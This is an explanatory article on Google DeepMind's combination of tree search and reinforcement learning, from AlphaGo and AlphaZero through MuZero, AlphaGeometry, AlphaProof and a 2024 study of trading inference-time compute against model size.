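# Google DeepMind on search, learning and inference-time reasoning, from AlphaGo to Gemini Deep Think

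## 2016 to 2022: how AlphaGo and its successors joined search to learning

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Since 2016 its researchers have built a series of systems on the claim that a neural network that guesses well becomes much stronger when it can also search, trying out continuations before choosing one, and that the search results can train the network to guess better. AlphaGo made the idea famous in March 2016, when it beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at the board game Go. Demis Hassabis, who led the laboratory until August 2026, has argued since 2023 that language models need this combination of search and learning. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) counts AlphaGo's search and planning among the ingredients of a future general AI.

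A system of this kind uses computation first in training and then at inference, when it answers a question or chooses a move. The computation it uses at inference is called inference-time compute, or test-time compute. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book on the theory of deep learning, lists several ways to use it, including drawing multiple samples, deliberating for longer and searching over partial solutions.

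Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. In Go the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The policy is the part of the system that proposes what to do next and rates each option; in Go it assigns a probability to every legal move. The value function is a learned estimate of the eventual outcome from the current position. A verifier is anything that judges a candidate answer. In Go, the rules are an exact verifier for finished games because they determine who won, and the value function is a fallible substitute for unfinished ones.

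### How AlphaGo chose a move

A typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can search every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo used two neural networks to reduce the search. A policy network made the search narrower by concentrating it on a few plausible moves, and a value network made it shallower by predicting the winner long before the end of the game. The team trained the policy network on nearly 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy of it with reinforcement learning, by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and trained the value network on the outcomes of about 30 million further self-play games.

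During play, AlphaGo combined the two networks by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a form of tree search, which means exploring branching sequences of steps and using the results to decide which branch to follow. One move went like this:

1. Select: starting from the current board, the program follows a path through the tree of positions it has already examined. At each position it picks the move with the highest sum of two numbers, the move's average result so far and a bonus for moves that the policy favours and the search has seldom tried.
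2. Expand: at the edge of the tree the program adds a new position and stores the policy network's probability for each legal move there. The 2016 version waited until a move had collected about 40 visits before doing so.
3. Evaluate: the value network estimates who will win from the position at the edge. The 2016 version also played the game out to the end with a fast, crude policy (a "rollout") and gave the two verdicts equal weight.
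4. Back up: the program carries the verdict back along the path, adding one visit to each move on it and updating that move's average.
5. Play: after many such simulations, the program plays the most visited move.

AlphaGo played the most visited move, even when another move had a better average. Silver and colleagues chose visit count because it is less sensitive to outliers, while a move with only a few visits can have a high average by luck. When the most visited move and the best-scoring move differed, AlphaGo kept searching, so it was already using extra inference-time compute on positions where its search had left some doubt.

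Everything turns on the bonus in the first step. In the form that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero made standard, the program picks the move *a* in position *s* with the highest

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to a)

where Q is the move's average result, P is the policy's probability for it and c is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has made 100 visits from this position. Move A has an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.6 and 80 visits, so it scores 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 10 / 81, or about 0.61. Move B has an average of only 0.45 and a probability of 0.3, but it has had just 20 visits, and it scores 0.45 + 1.5 × 0.3 × 10 / 21, or about 0.66. The program explores B next. If B's average stayed at 0.45, B would receive eight more visits before A went back in front.

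So the policy has the most influence early in the search, and the accumulated evidence later outweighs it. A wrong guess by the policy usually only wastes some search time, unless the policy gives a good move a probability so close to zero that the search never tries it.

In the 2016 tests, the policy network playing without search had an Elo rating of 1,517. (A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent is expected to win about 75% of games.) The full program, running on a single machine with five seconds a move, reached 2,890. Its search used both the value network and rollouts to evaluate positions. Without the value network the rating fell to 2,416, and without rollouts it fell to 2,177. Spreading the program over more than twenty times as many processors added 250 points, a smaller difference than either of these components made.

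In the same paper, the RL-trained policy beat the policy trained on human games in more than 80% of their matches, yet AlphaGo searched better with the human-trained one. The researchers guessed that this was because people's choices spread over various promising moves, while RL concentrates on a single move. If so, the network that plays best on its own may not be the best one to guide a search.

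### Training the network on its own search

The 2016 program used search only after its networks had finished learning. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues moved search inside the training loop and stopped using human games, as they described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, used one network with two outputs, a policy **p** and a value v, and began from random play. At each position in a self-play game, it ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds, and turned the visit counts into new move probabilities, **π**. It chose its move from **π**, and at the end of the game the rules of Go determined the result z.

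Training then adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second pushes the network's move probabilities **p**, computed without search, towards the probabilities **π** that the search produced. The third discourages extreme weights, where θ stands for the network's weights and c is a small constant unrelated to the one in the selection rule. The search usually picks much stronger moves than the raw network, so **π** is a better policy than **p**. The network learns to reach in one pass what had taken 1,600 simulations, and the next round of search starts from the improved network. DeepMind (2017) described the program as becoming "its own teacher", though the rules of Go still decided every game, which kept the program from merely confirming its own judgements.

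After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Part of the improvement came from network design rather than the new training loop. In comparisons on identical data, switching to a more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging policy and value into one network added roughly another 600. A cleaner test of the loop compared the self-taught player with a network of the same design trained on human games. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within its first day of training.

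The same paper contains the most quoted measurement of what search adds. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Its network alone, playing the move with the highest probability, rated 3,055. A gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would almost never beat the full program. This measures only the benefit of search during play, because the network had also learned from millions of games played with search. Without search, it rated just 89 points below the 2015 AlphaGo (3,144), which used a full tree search and 176 graphics processors. Training had given the network much of the strength that the earlier program got from search.

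In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues then removed features specific to Go, such as the use of the board's symmetries, and ran nearly the same settings on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. They called the result AlphaZero and published the journal account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, in 2018. In the 2017 matches, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and gained more from extra thinking time. The two programs ran on different hardware, so the position counts show how selective AlphaZero's search was but offer little evidence of which program used less computation.

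The same algorithm worked for chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind's researchers trained a separate network for each game. DeepMind said training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well.

### MuZero: searching without the rules

AlphaZero learned how to play, but its programmers gave it the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) identified three ways its search used those rules: to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves at each point in the tree, and to recognise that a game had ended. The paper's program, MuZero, used a learned model instead for all three.

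MuZero's model has three parts. The first converts what the program observes, such as a board or the recent frames of a video game, into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate move and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third predicts a policy and a value from a hidden state, much as AlphaZero's network did from a board. Training unrolls the model five steps ahead and adjusts it only to make its predicted policies, values and rewards match what the search and the real game later produced, so the hidden state need not resemble a Go position. MuZero still used the real rules in part, because the game itself determined which moves were legal in the current position and who had won.

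MuZero equalled AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it in Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. Follow-up experiments tested whether longer searches improved its play. In Go, MuZero had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, but it kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer and matched a program that searched using the true rules. In Atari, more search helped only a little and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that the learned model was less accurate in Atari than in Go, which would make the results of longer searches less reliable.

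Yet search did help in Atari during training. The team trained several networks on Ms. Pac-Man with different amounts of search, then tested them all with 50 simulations per move. The networks trained with more search improved faster. This is only one game, but it separates two benefits that the Go results combine. Search can provide valuable training targets even where longer search during play adds almost nothing.

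### What a unit of search is worth in training

If training can absorb what search finds, more training should reduce the search needed to reach a given level of play. Andy Jones, an independent researcher, published the best-known measurement of this trade-off in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones studied Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. He wrote a small, fast version of AlphaZero, trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and rated them against a program that plays those boards perfectly.

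On the 9×9 board, Jones took networks from various stages of training and had each search trees of 1 to 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a fifteenfold cut in test-time compute with no loss of strength, until the search was down to a single position. At that rate, a network that needed to search 300 positions to reach a given rating would need about 20 after ten times as much training, if its size stayed the same.

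Jones had expected test-time compute to be much less effective than training compute. He suggested that the rates came out so close because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up. Most of the training compute in these systems is also spent on search. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), which extended the study of training compute to Connect Four and Pentago, leaves network updates out of its count because generating the self-play games takes so much more compute. The trade-off in Hex is therefore mostly between searching many positions during training and searching one position during play.

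The best balance between training and search also depends on how many games a program will play, because training happens once and search happens at every move. Longer training makes more sense for a program that will play billions of games, and harder search for one that will play only a handful. The figure of fifteen may not hold elsewhere, since it comes from one game on a board small enough that the best agents reached perfect play.

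### What the games supplied

AlphaGo Zero started without human examples, but Silver and colleagues report giving it the legal moves in each position, a perfect simulator of what each move does, and a rule for scoring the final position. The usual human ways of scoring Go are not well defined if play stops before the players have settled their borders, so the team trained the program under a rule that assigns a score to any final board.

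Ordinary language has these features only in weaker form. A language model chooses each word from a fixed vocabulary, and the effect of adding a word to a text is perfectly predictable. But the steps worth searching over are larger, such as a claim or a change of approach, and nobody can list all the options. Their consequences often lie outside the text, such as a reader's reply or the result of an experiment. MuZero's Atari results suggest that search helps little when the model used to predict consequences is poor.

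The greater difficulty is the lack of a definite result, since no rule scores an essay or a piece of advice. In Go, the rules determine who won each training game, and that result corrects the value function, so the search concentrates its visits on moves that lead to real wins. With an evaluator that is never corrected, the same search will concentrate on whatever answers the evaluator overrates. Formal mathematics is the exception because a computer can check every step of a proof. DeepMind chose it for AlphaProof, which Hassabis calls the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture.

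## 2023 to July 2024: Hassabis's plan for Gemini, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

In June 2023, about a year before AlphaProof appeared, Hassabis told Wired that Gemini, the family of large language models Google was then training, would combine "some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" with the language abilities of large models. The techniques he had in mind included reinforcement learning and tree search, according to The Decoder's report on the interview, *Deepmind founder shares details on Gemini, Google's next-gen response to GPT-4*.

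When Google launched Gemini in December 2023, Hassabis described planning as an ability still to be developed. The journalist Casey Newton asked him in Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* whether Gemini might be good at planning. Hassabis answered that planning was "in our heritage" and that his team was "pushing hard on that". Later in the interview he listed it under "blue-sky research", among the abilities "that current systems don't have".

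He gave a fuller account in early 2024 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Demis Hassabis*. The large model would predict the world, and "AlphaZero-like planning mechanisms on top" would chain lines of reasoning together and search among them. Patel asked how anyone could get enough compute for this. Hassabis replied that a better model needs less search. AlphaZero examines far fewer positions than a traditional chess program, he said, and a human grandmaster examines only a few hundred.

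Patel then asked what would replace winning when the output is a thought instead of a game. Hassabis conceded that rewards are much harder to specify outside games, but he thought scientific problems usually offer a goal one can state. He also expected to start from existing human knowledge because he saw no sense in ignoring it, even if a system could in theory learn everything from scratch, as AlphaZero had.

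### What the first Gemini contained

Google's Gemini Team described the first Gemini models in a technical report, *Gemini* (2023). The team trained a transformer, the standard neural network design for language models, on text, images, audio and video, and then on examples of good answers. After human raters judged the model's answers, the team trained a reward model to predict those judgements and used reinforcement learning to push Gemini towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The team described no tree search in the models themselves.

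Google DeepMind did use search in a separate system built on Gemini, the competitive programming agent AlphaCode 2. According to the company's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), fine-tuned versions of Gemini Pro generated up to a million programs for each problem. The system ran every program on the problem's public test, which eliminated about 95% of them, and grouped the rest by how they behaved on further inputs. A second fine-tuned Gemini model then scored the programs in the ten largest groups, and the system submitted the highest-scoring one from each group. This is close to best-of-N, in which a system samples N separate answers and keeps the one that a verifier scores highest. Unlike AlphaGo's search, it does not use the results of early steps to decide which later steps to explore.

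AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 contest problems, compared with 25% for its predecessor. Each tenfold increase in samples raised the score by a roughly constant amount. AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples to match the first AlphaCode's results with a million, which fits Hassabis's point that better models need less search. Its developers considered it too costly to operate at scale.

Gemini's headline result used extra inference-time compute too. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Gemini Ultra scored 90.04%, just above the 89.8% that the test's creators estimated for human experts. For each question, the model produced up to 32 chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. If enough of them agreed on an answer, the model gave that answer, and otherwise it answered directly. Google's *Introducing Gemini* described this as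 letting the model "think more carefully before answering difficult questions". With five worked examples in the prompt and without the vote, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 in the same format.

### AlphaGeometry: a guesser and a deduction engine

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, January 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, which uses two programs to prove theorems. A symbolic engine applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra until it reaches the conclusion or runs out of new facts. If it runs out before reaching the conclusion, a language model proposes an auxiliary construction, such as a point that is not in the original problem, and the engine tries again.

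To prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, the language model proposes D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three matching sides, so the angles at B and C are equal. Harder problems need several such points, and there are infinitely many candidates, so AlphaGeometry uses beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the model's most promising constructions at each stage.

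To make training data, Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of premises, had the engine deduce what it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. This gave them 100 million theorems with proofs. About 9 million of the proofs relied on a geometric point that the theorem did not mention, and the model learned to propose constructions by training on these proofs.

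AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. The engine alone solved 14. The system still solved 21 when its beam was cut from 512 constructions to 8.

Other researchers soon got similar scores with less learning. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) came within four problems of AlphaGeometry using purely symbolic methods, including an old algebraic technique. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), adding auxiliary points at random solved 25 of the 30 problems, and choosing them with a heuristic solved 28. On this benchmark, many quick attempts may achieve much of what had seemed to depend on AlphaGeometry's language model.

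*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) described the successor that Google DeepMind used in 2024. It solved 42 of 50 problems (84%) drawn from all the IMO geometry questions of 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the original AlphaGeometry. The team extended the formal language to express 88% of the questions, up from 66%, and cut the engine's average running time on a set of hard problems from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4. They based the new language model on Gemini. They also ran several differently configured searches at once. When an attempt failed, the system saved any facts it had proved about the original problem in a shared database, where the other searches could use them.

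In their tests, the language model solved two of 26 problems that needed a construction when it had one attempt at each, and nine when it had 32 varied samples per problem, without a search tree in either case. Results from a single search tree stopped improving beyond a beam of 128, a depth of four and 32 samples.

Neither version of AlphaGeometry learned as AlphaZero did. Their language models learned to predict the text of proofs that the engine had already produced. They had no reward or value function, and the outcomes of their searches on new problems never went back into training. Chervonyi and colleagues mention reinforcement learning only as a possible way to solve the remaining problems. A value function might have improved their results. In *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024), a learned value model raised the score of a rival program, TongGeometry,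 by about 7%, which took it to all 30 problems.

### AlphaProof: a proof as a game for one player

AlphaProof does follow AlphaZero's design. Google DeepMind announced it in July 2024, and the full method appeared in November 2025, when Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, published it in Nature. It works in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. A person using Lean usually builds a proof from tactics, short commands that change what remains to be proved. AlphaProof treats this as a game:

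| | AlphaZero playing Go | AlphaProof in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Stones on the board | Known facts and goals still to prove |
| Move | A legal placement | A tactic, written as text |
| Exact verifier | The rules, at the end of the game | Lean, at every step |
| Reward | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | −1 for each tactic |
| Starting point | An empty board | One of about 80 million problem statements |
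| Human examples | None | Code, mathematical text and steps from human proofs |

Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so the value of a position is minus the number of tactics still needed, and shorter proofs score better. A single 3-billion-parameter network takes the Lean position as input and produces both a policy, which suggests tactics, and a value.

The tree search needed changes because the possible tactics, unlike the legal moves in Go, cannot all be listed. AlphaProof samples six tactics from the policy at a time, discards those that Lean rejects, and samples more at positions that the search keeps returning to. It chooses among the tactics with nearly the same rule as AlphaZero, but the settings that Hubert and colleagues published almost remove the policy's influence on the rule's exploration bonus. A tactic to which the policy assigns 500 times the probability of another gets a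 bonus only about 3% larger. The policy therefore mainly determines which tactics enter the tree, and the choice among them depends mostly on the value estimates.

A second change handles proofs that split into parts. To prove "P and Q", AlphaProof must prove both, whereas at an ordinary position any one successful tactic is enough. It therefore searches an AND–OR tree, in which some branches are alternatives and others are all required. Where all are required, it concentrates on the unproved part that looks hardest. The value of such a position depends only on its longest branch. If P needs three more tactics and Q needs five, the value is −5, not −8. Two parts needing four tactics each would give −4, so the rule favours dividing a problem evenly.

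AlphaZero also had to commit to a move and wait for its opponent. AlphaProof has no opponent, so it keeps one tree for the whole attempt and can return to any earlier position until it finds a proof or its budget runs out.

### Training on 80 million statements

Self-play gave AlphaZero an endless supply of new positions from a single starting position. AlphaProof needed new theorems to practise on, but mathematicians had written relatively few in Lean. Hubert and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. They turned about 1 million problems into some 80 million formal statements by generating many versions of each. On a test set of 50 IMO problems, the model's translations were correct 60% of the time. Incorrect translations could still be useful, because they were usually valid statements of other problems, which AlphaProof could practise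 proving or disproving.

Before the main RL stage, the network learned from about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, and then from 300,000 steps in Mathlib, Lean's library of human-written proofs. During the RL stage, a scheduling program gave priority to problems that AlphaProof had not yet tried or had solved only some of the time, and increased the search budget after failures. AlphaProof then trained on the tactics in the proofs and disproofs that Lean had accepted. It learned nothing from failed attempts, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned from lost games as well as won ones.

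This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. Translating the problems took another 100,000. The trained network needed far less search. By the end of training, it could solve about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 simulations each, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more. Jones had measured the same kind of tradeoff between training and search in Hex.

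### What more computation bought on each problem

After training, AlphaProof can use more compute on a hard problem by running a longer tree search or by test-time RL, in which it trains further on variants of that one problem. A Gemini model writes simpler cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous problems, and the most promising variants become the basis for more. Up to 15 rounds of this produce hundreds of thousands of variants. AlphaProof then runs its usual training loop on the variants and the original problem until it proves the original or reaches its compute limit.

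Hubert and colleagues tested both methods on 258 past IMO problems, leaving out geometry, and on 189 problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Average computation per problem | IMO, all | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 44.8 | 38.6 | 11.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 53.1 | 61.3 | 13.5 | 39.4 |
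| Test-time RL, 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 67.9 | 70.3 | 17.6 | 45.5 |
| Test-time RL, 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 72.6 | 75.7 | 20.3 | 56.1 |

Increasing the search computation 360-fold, from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, added 10.5 points on the IMO problems and 11.5 on the Putnam, or a little over one point per doubling. Test-time RL at 500 TPU-days used 1,000 times as much computation as the 12-hour search and added another 14.6 and 16.7 points. That is about one and a half points per doubling, slightly more than the gain from search.

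It is unclear from these figures how much of the gain came from learning, because search alone was tested only up to 12 TPU-hours. With 500 TPU-days, it might have closed some of the gap. Still, the strongest results came from a system that changed its own network while working on a problem. AlphaGo used a fixed network even in hard positions, whereas AlphaProof trains a specialist network for the problem, and much of its inference-time compute goes into that training.

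Extra computation helped much more in some subjects than in others. The solve rate in number theory rose from 38.6% to 75.7%, with most of the gain coming from search alone. In combinatorics, which deals with counting and arrangements, it rose from 11.2% to 20.3%, or about seven more problems out of 77. Training data may be part of the reason. The translator correctly translated only a third of the combinatorics problems in its IMO test, against 77% in number theory, so AlphaProof probably had fewer faithful examples to learn from. Combinatorics problems may also be harder to prove with Lean's definitions and tactics.

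### The 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind tried both systems on the six problems of the July 2024 IMO. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. It did not solve either combinatorics problem. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions under the contest's rules and gave all four full marks. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports a total of 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

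AlphaProof's conditions differed from the students' in two main ways. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days of test-time RL. People also translated the problems into Lean by hand. Hubert and colleagues say the judges they consulted cared mainly about whether the system could solve a formally stated problem. The translation was difficult, though, and experts failed to formalise one of the combinatorics problems on the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated all three problems that AlphaProof solved.

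AlphaProof also had help finding answers. Some problems ask for an unknown, such as all functions with a certain property, and Lean can check a proof only once someone has stated the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, using Python, generated 500 candidate answers for each such problem. AlphaProof searched for ten minutes per candidate and disproved 99% of the wrong ones for the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the hardest.

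Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups and that problems should not take days to solve. They defend the work as "foundational, pathfinding research", because showing that something is possible often takes resources that later work can reduce. They also offer other researchers an interactive tool for exploring the system. They leave open whether test-time RL would carry over to research mathematics, which often requires inventing new concepts, whereas competition problems draw on a fixed stock of them.

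Google DeepMind also tried the same six problems on a Gemini-based system that reasoned in ordinary language and didn't need the problems translated into Lean. In 2024 it said the results "showed great promise" but gave no score. A year later, a version of Gemini that worked this way reached the gold-medal standard.

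## 2024: measuring whether thinking time can replace model size

A language model that reasons in ordinary language has no equivalent of Lean, the exact checker that AlphaProof relied on. To search over its own reasoning, it needs a learned verifier, which can be wrong. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, August 2024) measured how much extra inference-time compute improves a model's answers under those conditions, and whether it can replace a larger model. Jones had measured a similar trade-off in Hex, where the rules determine the winner.

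Charlie Snell, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, did the work as an intern at Google DeepMind, with Jaehoon Lee, Kelvin Xu and Aviral Kumar of the lab. The paper does not describe how Google trains or runs its products. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 narrows the title by adding "for Reasoning".

All the experiments used PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model older than Gemini, and 500 test questions from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The researchers chose mathematics because they expected extra thinking to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the hard part is drawing inferences from it.

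### Revising answers and scoring steps

Snell and colleagues tested two ways to use extra compute: changing what the model proposes, and searching among its proposals with a verifier.

The researchers changed the model's proposed answers by having it revise them. Asking a model to correct itself does little for mathematical reasoning, so they trained it to make corrections. They sampled 64 answers to each training question and built sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, preferring wrong answers whose text resembled the right one. The model learned to write the right answer after reading the wrong ones. On a new question, it could then produce a long chain of attempts, reading the last four each time, and its accuracy rose gradually along the chain.

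The training sequences never showed a correct answer being revised, and the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. The researchers therefore used a verifier or a majority vote to choose among all the answers in the chain instead of taking the last one.

For search, they trained a process reward model (PRM), a learned verifier that scores each step of a solution and not only its final answer. They first trained it on a public collection of human judgements of GPT-4's solutions. Even best-of-N could exploit the resulting PRM, perhaps because PaLM 2's solutions looked different from GPT-4's. They then trained a second PRM without human judgements. PaLM 2 finished the problem several times from each step of a sampled solution, and the share of attempts that reached the known answer became that step's target score. If 4 of 16 attempts succeeded, the target would be 0.25.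 The PRM estimates PaLM 2's chance of success from a given step, much as AlphaGo's value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position.

The researchers compared three ways of using it:

- Best-of-N, in their version, adds up the PRM's scores for all the solutions that share a final answer. Three solutions that end in 12 and score 0.4 each would beat one that ends in 15 and scores 0.9.
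- Beam search samples N versions of the first step and keeps the highest-scoring ones, a quarter of them in one setting. It then samples four continuations of each and repeats the process until the solutions are complete.
- Lookahead search works like beam search, but before scoring a step it writes up to *k* further steps and uses the PRM's score at the end of that preview. A three-step preview makes the search four times as expensive.

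### A stronger search found more of the verifier's mistakes

With small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. As the budget grew towards 256 solutions, its lead shrank and it often fell behind. On the easier questions, beam search became less accurate as its budget increased. Some of its solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long, yet the PRM scored them highly. On harder questions, where the model rarely found the right answer unaided, beam search did better than best-of-N. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of questions.

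Lookahead search, the closest of the three search methods to AlphaGo's, generally did worst at equal compute budgets. Snell and colleagues attributed this to the extra computation needed to look ahead, and suggested that the most powerful search method also exploited the process reward model (PRM) the most. New results did not correct this PRM the way game results had corrected the value function in Go.

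They called lookahead a special case of MCTS without the random exploration. They argued that exploration mainly helps a system learn its value function, and theirs was already trained. But AlphaGo's networks were also fixed during matches, and its search still used an exploration bonus that could send it back to a neglected move. Beam search never returns to a step it has dropped. The poor result for lookahead is therefore weak evidence about full MCTS. The conference version leaves open the possibility that lookahead would improve with a value function trained through MCTS, which is closer to what AlphaZero had.

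### Choosing the method by difficulty

Since no method was best everywhere, Snell and colleagues proposed a "compute-optimal" rule, which picks the best method for a given question difficulty and compute budget. They measured how difficult each question was for the particular model by sampling 2,048 answers to it, then ranked the questions by the share of correct answers and divided them into five equal bins. These bins were better than MATH's own difficulty labels at predicting which method would help. They chose the method for each bin using half of its questions and tested it on the other half.

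The model could revise its answers in one long chain or several shorter ones. A single chain worked best on easy questions, probably because the first attempt was already close. On harder questions, the best approach was a mixture, with several fresh attempts and revisions to each.

With the rule, 64 revised answers could do better than best-of-N with 256. In PRM search, 16 solutions nearly matched best-of-N with 64. The paper's claim of a fourfold saving is based on these results, though its closing discussion gives a range of two to four times.

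The saving doesn't count the computation needed to estimate difficulty. Drawing 2,048 samples to learn how best to use 64 would take far more computation than the rule saves. The researchers acknowledged this and suggested reusing those samples in the search or training a model to predict difficulty directly. They also tested estimating difficulty from the verifier's scores, without the correct answers. This kept most of the benefit, though less for PRM search at large budgets, and still required the 2,048 samples. The fourfold figure is best read as the possible saving if the difficulty of each question were already known.

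### The exchange with a model 14 times larger

The paper's title is based on a second comparison, between PaLM 2-S* with extra inference-time compute and a model with about 14 times as many parameters that answered each question once. To make the comparison fair, Snell and colleagues gave both models the same total number of arithmetic operations across pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) and inference.

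Let P be the small model's number of parameters, Dpre the number of tokens it reads in pretraining, and Dinf the number it would generate in use without any extra thinking. Pretraining costs about 6·P·Dpre operations. Inference costs about 4·P·Dinf, half for generating the text and half for running the verifier. A model with M times as many parameters multiplies both costs by M. For the small model to reach the same total, its inference compute must be multiplied by

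M + 1.5 · (Dpre/Dinf) · (M − 1)

The first term reflects how much more compute the larger model needs each time someone uses it. The second is the pretraining compute saved by keeping the model small, spread over all the text the small model will generate. If it will generate little text, each answer gets a large share of the savings.

The researchers tried three ratios of inference tokens to pretraining tokens. At a ratio of 0.08, the multiplier is 14 + 1.5 × 12.5 × 13, or about 258.

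| Inference tokens per pretraining token | Multiplier for the small model | Where the small model won, using revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 258 | Easy, medium and hard questions |
| 0.40 | 63 | Easy and medium questions |
| 11 | 16 | Easy questions |

At the lowest ratio, the small model with revisions did 21.6% better than the larger model on easy questions. At the middle ratio it did 3.5% better on medium questions, and at the highest it did 37.2% worse on hard ones. These differences are relative, so if the larger model solved 50% of a group of questions, a 21.6% lead would mean the small model solved about 61%.

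PRM search was a much weaker substitute for model size than trained revisions. It was 19.1% ahead of the larger model on easy questions at the lowest ratio, but 35.6% behind on medium questions at the middle ratio and 52.9% behind on hard ones at the highest. The evidence that thinking time can replace model size therefore comes mostly from trained revisions, and much less from PRM search, which uses a learned value estimate to search over steps and is closer to AlphaGo's approach.

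Simple probability helps explain this pattern. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a question on each independent attempt, 16 attempts give it an 82% chance of at least one right answer. If its chance is 0.1%, 16 attempts give only 1.6%, and 258 give about 23%. Even when one of those 258 answers is right, the verifier must pick it out from hundreds of wrong ones. A larger model can raise the chance of success on each attempt, which is why it does better on hard questions unless the small model has an enormous compute budget.

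Heavy use also favours the larger model, just as it favoured longer training in games, because the compute saved on pretraining is spread over many answers and adds little to each. Low ratios of inference to pretraining compute apply to systems that generate limited amounts of text, such as those producing solutions to train their next versions.

### How much the comparison supports

The experiment compares a small model given extra thinking time with a larger one given none, so it does not show how a developer should divide a budget between size and thinking time if both models can use extra time. Both models were also trained on the same amount of data, although developers often increase data along with size. A larger model trained on more data might have performed better for the same money.

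The formula favours the small model by counting verifier compute for the larger model, which used no verifier. Without that addition, the three multipliers would be about 251, 56 and 9. The correction matters most at the highest ratio, where the small model was already weakest.

The comparison also grouped questions by difficulty using the correct answers, which no deployed system would have. Each of the five groups held only 100 questions, all from one subject, and the comparison covered only one family of models. Snell and colleagues said it was unclear how far their findings would extend beyond mathematics and other areas where answers are easy to check.

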